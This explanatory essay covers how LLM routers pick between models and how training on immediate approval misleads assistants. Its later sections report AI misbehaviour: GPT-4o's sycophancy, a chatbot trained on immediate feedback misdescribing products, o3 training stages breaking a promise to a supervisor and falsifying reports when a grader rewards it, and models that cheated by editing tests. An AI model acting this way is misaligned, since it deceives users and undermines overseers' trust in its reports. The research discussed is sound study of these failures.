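Suppose the strong model has an ability of 2 and the cheap one an ability of 0. Escalating a query, which means sending it to the strong model, then has these effects:

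| Difficulty | Cheap model | Strong model | Gain from escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

Escalating a query from a weaker model to a stronger one improves accuracy most when the query's difficulty is halfway between the two models' abilities. Both models usually answer the easiest queries correctly and fail the hardest ones, so a router with a limited budget should escalate the queries in between. In benchmark tests, Wang and colleagues escalated a fifth of the queries from gpt-oss-20b, a small, weak model, to Opus 5. Choosing queries between the 60th and 80th percentiles of difficulty gave accuracy 6.3 points higher than choosing the hardest fifth.

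The objective also favours short answers. Suppose escalating either of two queries would raise its chance of success by 30 points, but would add $10 per 1,000 queries for the one with a short answer and $100 for the one with a long answer. If the objective deducts half a point per dollar, the net gains are +25 and −20, so the router escalates only the query with the short answer. In the tests, escalating the 20% of queries with the shortest answers came within 1.6 points of escalating the hardest 20%, at 1.5% of the price. Wang and colleagues call this "accuracy hacking".

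Benchmarks differ in difficulty and answer length, so a router can score well by identifying which benchmark a query came from. This shortcut can fail when the mix of queries changes. A router trained mostly on hard mathematics, for example, may send all mathematics to the strong model, including trivial sums.

Whether these patterns are failures depends on what the company wants. If it wants the most correct answers for its money, leaving the hardest queries with the cheap model makes sense, because spending the same amount at difficulty 1 yields more than four times as many extra correct answers as at difficulty 4. Wang and colleagues would rather escalate the hardest queries, because they think users would want the more capable model to try. They acknowledge that this is a judgement and treat that part of their proposal as optional.

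A delayed outcome could help show whether a strong model's failed attempt is still useful to an engineer. The attempt might leave the engineer closer to a solution, which a label that only records right or wrong would not capture. It might also waste more of the engineer's time if the wrong answer is more convincing. These tests measured neither effect.

Wang and colleagues also propose charging every answer at its model's average cost, which removes the incentive to escalate queries with short answers. But a company that pays by the word saves money by escalating queries with short answers rather than long ones. The stronger criticism of the usual objective is that it counts every correct answer equally. If the long answers are reports and the short ones are trivia, a router can raise its accuracy while the reports, which matter more, get worse.

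A badly chosen objective cannot explain the gaps in the commercial routers' accuracy, though, because Wang and colleagues measured them by accuracy at actual cost, which is the objective itself. A router that had learned this objective well would at least have matched random choice. They attribute the gaps mainly to the list of models that each router chooses from. For example, OrcaRouter spread the test queries over 96 models, many of which were worse than a cheaper alternative. Even with perfect knowledge of each query's difficulty, choosing from the best longer list was never more than 1 point more accurate than choosing from the best pair of models.

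A router that predicts difficulty and sends the harder queries to Opus 5 responded to difficulty as intended, but was no more accurate than random choice. With gpt-oss-20b in place of Gemini 3.7 Flash, even a hypothetical router that knew the true difficulties and escalated the hardest queries first did worse than random choice, by 6.4 points at $40 per 1,000 queries. To get the most accuracy for the money, a router needs to predict how much escalating each query would improve accuracy, which difficulty indicates poorly.

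Fastino's own product instead picks the cheapest model whose predicted chance of success is at least 20% and within 15 percentage points of the best candidate's, according to the default settings in Pioneer's *Model Router*. In the Rasch example, it would send the query at difficulty 1 to the strong model, because that model's chance is 46 points higher. At difficulty 4, neither model reaches 20%, so the query would go to a fallback model the customer chose in advance.

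### Simple code and arithmetic

Routers that learn from preferences can rely heavily on a query's topic. Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025) tested three such open-source routers in *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* The routers' developers had trained them on about 80,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers, and about 120,000 more labelled with the help of GPT-4.

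Kassem and colleagues collected programming and arithmetic tasks that they considered simple enough for the weaker model to handle as well as the stronger one. An ideal router would have sent none of them to the stronger model. These are the shares that each router did send:

| Router | Short programming tasks | Easy problems from LeetCode | One-step arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 100% | 99.8% | 100% |
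| BERT classifier | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Language-model classifier | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Amazon Bedrock, Meta models | 32% | 24% | 70% |
| Amazon Bedrock, Anthropic models | 30% | 7% | 64% |

The two commercial routers on Amazon's Bedrock platform were less extreme on code, but they still sent most arithmetic queries to the stronger model. They chose between different pairs of models than the open-source routers did, so the results are only roughly comparable.

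In a version of the matched-pair test, Kassem and colleagues took queries that the router had sent to the weaker model, on subjects such as writing and role-play, and added words related to mathematics or coding. On average, this changed the router's choice for 98% of these queries. Adding words can change the task, but it is unlikely to have made nearly all of the queries too difficult for the weaker model.

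Changing the router's threshold did not solve the problem. Raising it from 0.6 to 0.8 reduced the share of one set of mathematics questions sent to the stronger model from 100% to zero. Queries on other subjects also moved from the stronger model to the weaker one.

Relying on topic also created a safety problem. Two of the open-source routers sent more than 90% of plainly harmful requests to the weaker model. Mistral-7B, the weaker model in these tests, complied with all of the harmful requests, while GPT-4o refused them all. A router trained on which answers people prefer is not specifically trained to account for this difference.

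Kassem and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too many coding and mathematics queries for which the stronger model was the right choice. They did not confirm this because doing so would have required sorting about 100,000 records by topic. The models they tested are now old, but commercial routers in August 2026 still depended much more on a query's source than on its difficulty.

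### Why different designs score alike

In *The Routing Plateau* (June 2026), Lu, Zhang and colleagues compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks under the same conditions. The best methods were almost equally accurate. When cost did not count, the top five differed by an average of only 0.22 percentage points, and none of the differences between them was statistically significant.

K-nearest neighbours, a decades-old method, was among the top scorers. It finds the most similar past queries and chooses the model that did best on them. It averaged 76.95%, compared with 77.01% for the highest-scoring method, and much more elaborate designs did no better.

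All the methods were far below an oracle, a hypothetical router that chooses after every model has answered and picks a correct answer if there is one. The best routers were 10.6 to 29.4 points behind it, depending on the benchmark. No real router could match the oracle, because those answers aren't available when the query arrives. The oracle also benefits from luck, since one of the nine models may guess correctly. To check how much luck mattered, Lu and colleagues had each model answer ten times on one benchmark and used the majority result. The oracle's accuracy fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%, so most of the gap remained.

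One explanation for the gap between routers and the oracle is that routers mainly learn which models are good overall. This works for most queries, but not for those that only a few models can answer, because those models are often not the strongest on average. On RouterBench, these queries made up 13% of the total and accounted for 64% of the gap.

Lu and colleagues built a set of about 302,000 labelled queries, more than ten times the size of their original set. Combining it with larger text encoders and more thorough training raised the accuracy of eight routers by an average of only 1.24 points. They suggest letting the router see the beginning of a model's answer, because the query alone may not contain enough information.

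The oracle's lead shows that different models succeed on different queries. This is compatible with the conclusion of Wang and colleagues that there is little to gain from routing. They looked at what a router could gain from knowing how hard a query is, which is much less than it could gain from knowing which models will get it right. Both studies found that a query's text gives only a rough idea of how well each model will do.

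### Needless use of expensive models

If a router has learned little more than which model is best on average, it may choose that model whenever the spending limit allows. Lai and Ye (2026), in *When Routing Collapses*, found this on RouterBench, which has 11 models. As they gradually raised the spending limit per query, existing routers eventually sent nearly every query to GPT-4, the strongest and most expensive model. An oracle that picked the cheapest of the equally good answers used GPT-4 for fewer than 20% of queries.

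The paper's first version, from February 2026, attributed the problem to prediction errors combined with near-ties. With no effective spending limit, the best model and the runner-up had exactly equal results on 94.9% of queries, so a tiny error could change which model appeared best. Lai and Ye added unbiased random noise to the true scores and reported that the oracle's choices shifted towards the strongest model.

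Errors in the router's scores explain why it would stop choosing the cheapest of several equally good models, but not why it would settle on the most expensive one. If 11 models are equally good and their errors are unbiased and equally large, the most expensive should win about one time in 11. The optimiser's curse makes the winning model look better than it is, but here it doesn't favour GPT-4 over the others.

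Lai and Ye's revised paper adds a persistent bias towards expensive models, which was missing from their earlier explanation. They now say that overpayment occurs when the router has this bias and models of equal quality are available. Suppose a router has learned only that GPT-4 is right 81% of the time and a cheaper model 79%. It will rank GPT-4 first on every query, even though the two models give equally good answers to most of them. Its predictions contain no random noise and are correct on average. This account also fits the finding by Lu and colleagues that routers mostly learn each model's average ability.

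The objective is again partly responsible. In Lai and Ye's set-up, the router has to find the best answer within a spending limit, and a lower cost within that limit matters only when two models tie exactly. The router's predictions are decimals such as 0.8137, which almost never tie, so picking GPT-4 is consistent with the objective.

Garg and Sagtani's routers were trained to predict the cheapest model that would succeed, and they failed in the opposite direction, almost always choosing the smallest model. In both cases the router barely distinguished between queries, and its developers' definition of a good choice determined which model it chose by default.

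One remedy, subtracting a cost penalty from every prediction, also discourages the router from using an expensive model when a query requires one. The revised paper tested a method of this kind, and it did not match the strongest model's quality on any of the four benchmarks. Lai and Ye's own method, EquiRouter, instead trains on pairs of models to rank the better one higher, or the cheaper one if they are equally good.

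EquiRouter matched the strongest model's quality at 89%, 88%, 95% and 78% of the cost of always using that model. Removing the rule that favours the cheaper of two equally good models raised those costs by 0.2 to 1.5 percentage points. The rule follows directly from the revised explanation, but its effect is small, so most of the saving probably comes from other parts of the design.

*Breaking the Tie*, published in October 2026, still attributes the collapse to noise in the results of single queries, and replaces those results with averages over groups of similar queries. Averaging makes the labels steadier, but it also removes differences between queries within a group, so it may encourage a router to choose by topic.

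### The GPT-5 router

The best-known router in a consumer product came with OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025. It sent each ChatGPT message either to a fast model or to a slower one that reasons at length before answering. *Introducing GPT‑5* (OpenAI, 2025) says that the company continuously trained the router on real signals, including when users switched models, how often they preferred a response, and measured correctness. OpenAI did not say how much weight each signal had.

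Each of these signals can mislead. A user who switches from the reasoning model to the fast one may have received a poor answer, or may just be tired of waiting. People can also prefer an answer that later turns out to be wrong.

The launch went badly, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the switcher had broken for part of the first day, making GPT-5 seem "way dumber", and that the company was changing how it decided between models (reproduced in Willison, 2025). Within a week, Goldman (2025) reported on the complaints in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*. Because the broken switcher was an engineering fault, those first complaints provide little evidence about the signals the router had learned from.

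The router changed which models people used. Altman said shortly after the launch that the share of free users who used reasoning models had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%.

OpenAI then withdrew the router from the free plan and the low-cost Go plan. Storyboard18's *ChatGPT free users shifted to GPT-5.2 Instant* (2025) dates the release note to December 11, 2025. Users on these plans got the fast model by default and had to select reasoning themselves. OpenAI said these users preferred the standard chat experience. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, a source familiar with the matter gave WIRED another reason: the router had reduced the number of daily ChatGPT users, because reasoning models could take minutes to answer. Reasoning also costs OpenAI more, which may have mattered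 for users who pay little or nothing.

According to the latest reports, from the same month, the router remained in place for the Plus and Pro plans, and OpenAI said it might return to the free plan once the technology had improved. OpenAI has released newer models since then, so this may be out of date. Axios reported in August 2026 that leading AI companies had launched menus that let users choose a model or a level of intelligence.

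The available evidence does not establish proxy over-optimisation in this case. That would require evidence that optimising the router's training signals made the result OpenAI cared about stall or get worse while the signals kept improving. OpenAI has not published figures for the signals or the result. The effect on daily use was reported by one unnamed source, with no published size and no control group, and slow answers are enough to explain it.

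Daily use is a proxy. If the reasoning model gave better answers but people disliked waiting for them, the router may have helped users learn more but made them return less often. Removing the router would then have favoured daily use, which is quick to measure, over the more important outcome. To find out, OpenAI could have randomly assigned some suitable questions to each model and checked weeks later whether the answers had solved the users' problems.

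### Routers that learn from live traffic

Other companies' routers also learn from data collected after deployment. OpenRouter's automatic router identifies the type of task and favours the models that OpenRouter's users have called most often for that type in the past seven days. Popularity is a proxy for quality, but it also reflects price, speed and publicity. If the router's own choices count towards the totals, it can keep a model popular by continuing to choose it, as the download rankings did for songs in the MusicLab experiment.

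OrcaRouter, which its developers described in 2026, learns from a reward that combines quality, cost, speed and reliability. It uses LinUCB, a method for learning by trial and error when the system sees a result only for the option it chose. For each model, LinUCB calculates

estimated reward for this query + bonus for uncertainty

and picks the model with the highest total. The bonus shrinks as results for a model accumulate. This is the reverse of a lower confidence bound. It gives little-known models a chance, but some users get worse answers while the router learns.

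OrcaRouter had the largest shortfall of the six commercial routers. Wang and colleagues first sent it 1,000 queries to learn from, but an even split among its 187 models would have given each only about five. A model that is right 60% of the time has an 8% chance of answering all five correctly, so about eight of 100 such models would have a perfect record. A busy live service would give the router far more data, so this result mainly shows that online learning is slow when there are many models to choose from.

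LinUCB also did poorly in the plateau study, where it averaged 74.7% across the five benchmarks, more than 2 points below the leading methods.

More traffic makes the estimates of the reward more accurate, but it cannot correct a reward that leaves out the delayed outcome. Suppose the help desk uses a fast model and a slow one to write repair instructions. Employees accept the fast model's instructions 78% of the time after a wait of 2 seconds, and the slow model's 90% of the time after 20 seconds. The reward is the acceptance rate minus 1 point for each second of waiting:

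| | Accepted | Wait | Reward | Still fixed after 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast model | 78% | 2 seconds | 76 | 55% |
| Slow model | 90% | 20 seconds | 70 | 70% |

The router will learn to prefer the fast model, and every further day of data will make it more certain.

A router that uses an uncertainty bonus still needs a random slice of requests. LinUCB always picks the model with the highest total of predicted reward and bonus, so the other model has no chance of being picked for that request, and inverse-propensity weighting cannot correct for this. As the bonus shrinks, the router also stops trying models it has learned to rate lower, which may include the one whose repairs last. The published tests of OrcaRouter and LinUCB graded answers immediately, so they don't show how either would affect an outcome that takes weeks to appear.

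## Training AI assistants on immediate approval

Developers also use scorers, the reward models mentioned earlier, to train the language models themselves. Reward models learn from judgements that people make when they read an answer. But the value of advice depends on whether it works, which may not be clear for weeks.

### Where the outcome drops out

The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has four steps:

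1. The developer trains a language model to imitate good example answers.
2. People read pairs of answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer.
3. The developer fits a reward model to these choices. If two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, the reward model predicts that people will prefer the first with probability 1 / (1 + e^(r₂ − r₁)). A lead of one point means a 73% chance.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to raise its average score, minus a penalty for moving away from the model produced in step 1.

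Step 2 leaves out the delayed outcome, because nobody asks the readers again after they have tried the advice. The later steps use only the readers' choices, so they cannot recover that outcome, and collecting more choices of the same kind doesn't help. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* gives the example of a valid proof and a fabricated argument that get the same score.

Suppose an employee asks the help desk's assistant about a laptop that keeps freezing. The assistant could promise that a restart will fix it, or explain that the memory is probably failing and a restart will only hide the fault for a few days. Many readers would prefer the first answer, at least until the laptop froze again.

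A rating given right after reading an answer depends on the reader's forecast of how the advice will turn out, whereas same-day closure records something that has already happened. Much of the information behind that forecast comes from the answer itself, so an assistant can earn a higher rating by giving better advice or by making the reader more optimistic.

### Judging advice with hindsight

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this incentive by showing evaluators a simulated consequence before asking for their judgement. In their main experiment, a chatbot advised customers in an online shop. Each customer had one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution in a television, and a choice of three products. Only the chatbot could see the full list of features.

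Liang and colleagues measured the true utility of each conversation. A conversation scored 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the customer bought an unsuitable product. If the customer bought a suitable product, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. For example, if the two televisions with 8K resolution cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one scored 1 and buying the more expensive one scored 0.77.

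A large language model played the customers and compared pairs of conversations, producing 10,000 training comparisons. Under immediate feedback, it judged straight after the conversation. Under partial hindsight, it first learned whether the product it had bought met the requirement. Liang and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Llama-2-7b, on each kind of comparison. They used PPO, which trains against a reward model, and DPO, which learns from the comparisons directly:

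| Training method | Feedback | Average rating (−1 to +1) | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | +0.18 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | +0.18 |

An average true utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something unsuitable. Yet the customers' satisfaction was close to the maximum. True utility declined steadily during training on immediate feedback, without the initial rise seen in the over-optimisation curves of Gao and colleagues. In one conversation, the chatbot trained on immediate feedback recommended a $1,010 television as the cheapest with 8K resolution, although its list did not specify that television's resolution. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended the $1,438 television.

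Liang and colleagues also tested two trained chatbots, based on the newer Llama-3-8b, on 200 people who made imaginary purchases:

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | +0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

The difference between the first two ratings is about a third of its standard error. A company that compared the chatbots by immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer either one.

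### The objection that the consequences are simulated

Liang and colleagues argue that hindsight helps even if the simulation is inaccurate. The simulator doesn't take the chatbot's claims as evidence about the product, so the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating them. When they replaced the large simulator with the small model that the chatbot was based on, true utility under PPO fell only from 0.18 to 0.12.

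This answers only part of the objection. If a simulator wrongly predicted that restarts fix failing memory, an assistant trained on its predictions would learn to recommend restarts. The assistant could no longer gain by overstating how well its advice works, but training would still favour any advice the simulator overrated.

The shop was also easy to simulate, because the consequence was a fact already on the product list. Predicting whether a repair will hold for 60 days is much harder. The check against real people covered only the simulated customers' behaviour. In ten scenarios, the language model always preferred the same shop as the majority of 30 people, and 95% of its actions matched theirs. This result supports using the model to imitate customers, but it isn't evidence that the model can predict what will happen to them.

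Partial hindsight also has a selective labels problem, since customers learn nothing about the products they didn't buy. One chatbot trained this way told a customer that only a $950 dishwasher had adjustable racks, when a $770 one had them too. The customer got a suitable dishwasher and had no reason to complain.

How long evaluators wait before judging also matters. Liang and colleagues derive an upper bound on how much judging after a given time can misstate the difference between two assistants. If each day's benefit counts for 5% less than the previous day's, the bound is 66% of the largest possible difference after a week and 4% after 60 days.

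### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

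The combined model also generally scored well on prepared test questions, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, and OpenAI had no launch test for it. The company decided to trust the users' reactions over the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

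The trial with users was a poor check on the new signal because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. If the model had learned to earn approval by agreeing with people, that would have looked like an improvement in the trial. The testers' impressions were useful because they were not part of the reward.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong with the model. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours.

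OpenAI is much less certain about the cause than about these events. It believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, had said more firmly that the company focused too much on short-term feedback. Neither account reports retraining the model without the thumbs signal, which would have isolated that signal's effect.

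The episode is stronger evidence of proxy over-optimisation than the withdrawal of the GPT-5 router, because OpenAI itself judged that the model had become worse while users' reactions looked good. But OpenAI published no figures for the decline or for the reactions. It also withdrew the model too soon for anyone to observe outcomes that take weeks, such as whether people regretted acting on the model's encouragement.

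OpenAI said it would treat behaviour problems, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the user trials look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, let volunteers try updates early, and describe each update's known limitations.

OpenAI planned to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily in training, but did not say how it would measure this. In August 2025, it said it had changed how it used feedback and was improving how it measured long-term usefulness. Long-term satisfaction would be a better proxy than a thumbs-up, but people can stay satisfied for months with an assistant that never tells them they are wrong.

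### Asking people again later

*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Sproul and colleagues, 2026) proposes collecting real second judgements instead of simulating them. Its browser extension, BITE, detects chatbot conversations on nine topics, such as travel, shopping and homework, and prompts the user to rate them straight away. It then monitors the user's Gmail for a message on the same topic with similar wording, such as a booking confirmation. When one appears, BITE shows the conversation again and prompts the user to say whether they would now rate it differently. Users can also choose to share their browsing history from the time in between.

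Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It captured 182 conversations, and 71 of them received both ratings, on average 44 hours apart. People often changed their minds, usually for the worse:

| Rating | Raised | Lowered | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | above 0.1 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | 0.045 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | above 0.1 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | 0.068 |

One participant relied on ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy and confidently repeated it in an email to colleagues. A colleague then pointed out that the policy had been repealed. An immediate rating would not have reflected the error, because the participant had no doubts when reading the answer.

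The evidence for a general fall in trust is weak. Gebreegziabher and colleagues tested five kinds of rating, including harmfulness, and five independent tests have a 23% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05 by luck. More than half of the conversations never got a second rating, and those that did may have been unusual. About 69% of the captured conversations were about homework. A matching email doesn't prove that anyone followed the advice.

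Second judgements also have faults. People may think they should have seen a mistake coming, and repeated questions can make them more critical. One participant said the surveys had made the chatbot's habit of agreeing more noticeable. Gebreegziabher and colleagues did not measure whether the advice had worked, and they have not trained a model on the ratings. The study shows that the extension can collect changes of mind, but not yet that training on them would produce a better assistant.

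### Later training stages and the grader

Even with a better signal, a problem may remain if training teaches a model to do whatever it believes the grader rewards. The grader is the process that scores the model's answers, such as a reward model or a program that runs tests on code. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this tendency reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a model that follows the grader behaves the same as one that follows its developers whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

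Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore created disagreements. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. For one copy, the documents said that the grader rewards one style of code and that users prefer another. For the second copy, they swapped the two preferences. The measure of reward-seeking is

share using style 1 when the grader rewards style 1 − share using style 1 when the grader rewards style 2

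In the documents, users want the opposite of what the grader rewards, because a model that learned only what the grader rewards might infer that users want it too.

They applied this to four stages of a training run for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, before any safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later stages sided more with the grader against users, against OpenAI's leadership and against a fictional EU law. In documents where two of the other parties conflicted, the results changed much less.

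Another test set honesty against finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool, then either keep the promise and fail or break it and succeed. These are the shares of runs in which it broke the promise:

| Training stage | Documents say the grader rewards finishing | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

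Later training made the model's honesty depend much more on the grader, rather than simply making it less honest. When the documents said that the grader rewarded honesty, the late version kept its promise more often than the early one. A second test, on falsifying regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern.

These results come from one training run and mostly short programming tasks. The increase was clear on two of the four main coding tests and mixed on the other two. Training on the documents might have changed the model in unintended ways, although those changes could explain the trend only if they affected later stages differently from earlier ones. The grader in the documents was an automatic code checker, so the experiment doesn't show that training on users' approval has the same effect.

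### How pursuing approval differs from selecting badly

The help desk's routing scorer selects badly because it was trained on the wrong label. It gives the same request the same scores whether or not anyone is checking. To make it favour lasting repairs, the desk would have to retrain it, because an instruction would have no effect.

A language model can also acquire a fixed bad habit, such as flattering people because flattering answers scored well, without representing the people who gave the scores. OpenAI's accounts of GPT-4o are consistent with such a habit and contain no evidence of reward-seeking.

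A reward-seeking model changes its behaviour when its information about the grader changes. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the o3 study, includes a hand-picked example. The model answered 4 when a user asked for an odd number but stray text in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones.

Habits and reward-seeking may be connected. Højmark and colleagues tested two models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests while being trained by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. On one measure of coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 percentage points before this training to 86 after it in one model, and from 2 to 15 in the other. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so the training had apparently taught the models more than how to edit tests.

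A fixed scorer's results on a random sample of cases are a fair guide to its results on similar cases. But a reward-seeking model may do well on a test because it detects what the test rewards, then behave differently where it detects no grader. Trying to correct flattery by penalising it in training might likewise teach the model to avoid it only in situations that carry a penalty.

Delayed outcomes are still useful as long as the model cannot tell which cases the developer will follow up and cannot influence the record. If the help desk counts a repair as lasting whenever the employee doesn't complain for 60 days, an assistant can score well by persuading employees that occasional freezing is normal. The laptop's error log would be harder for the assistant to influence.
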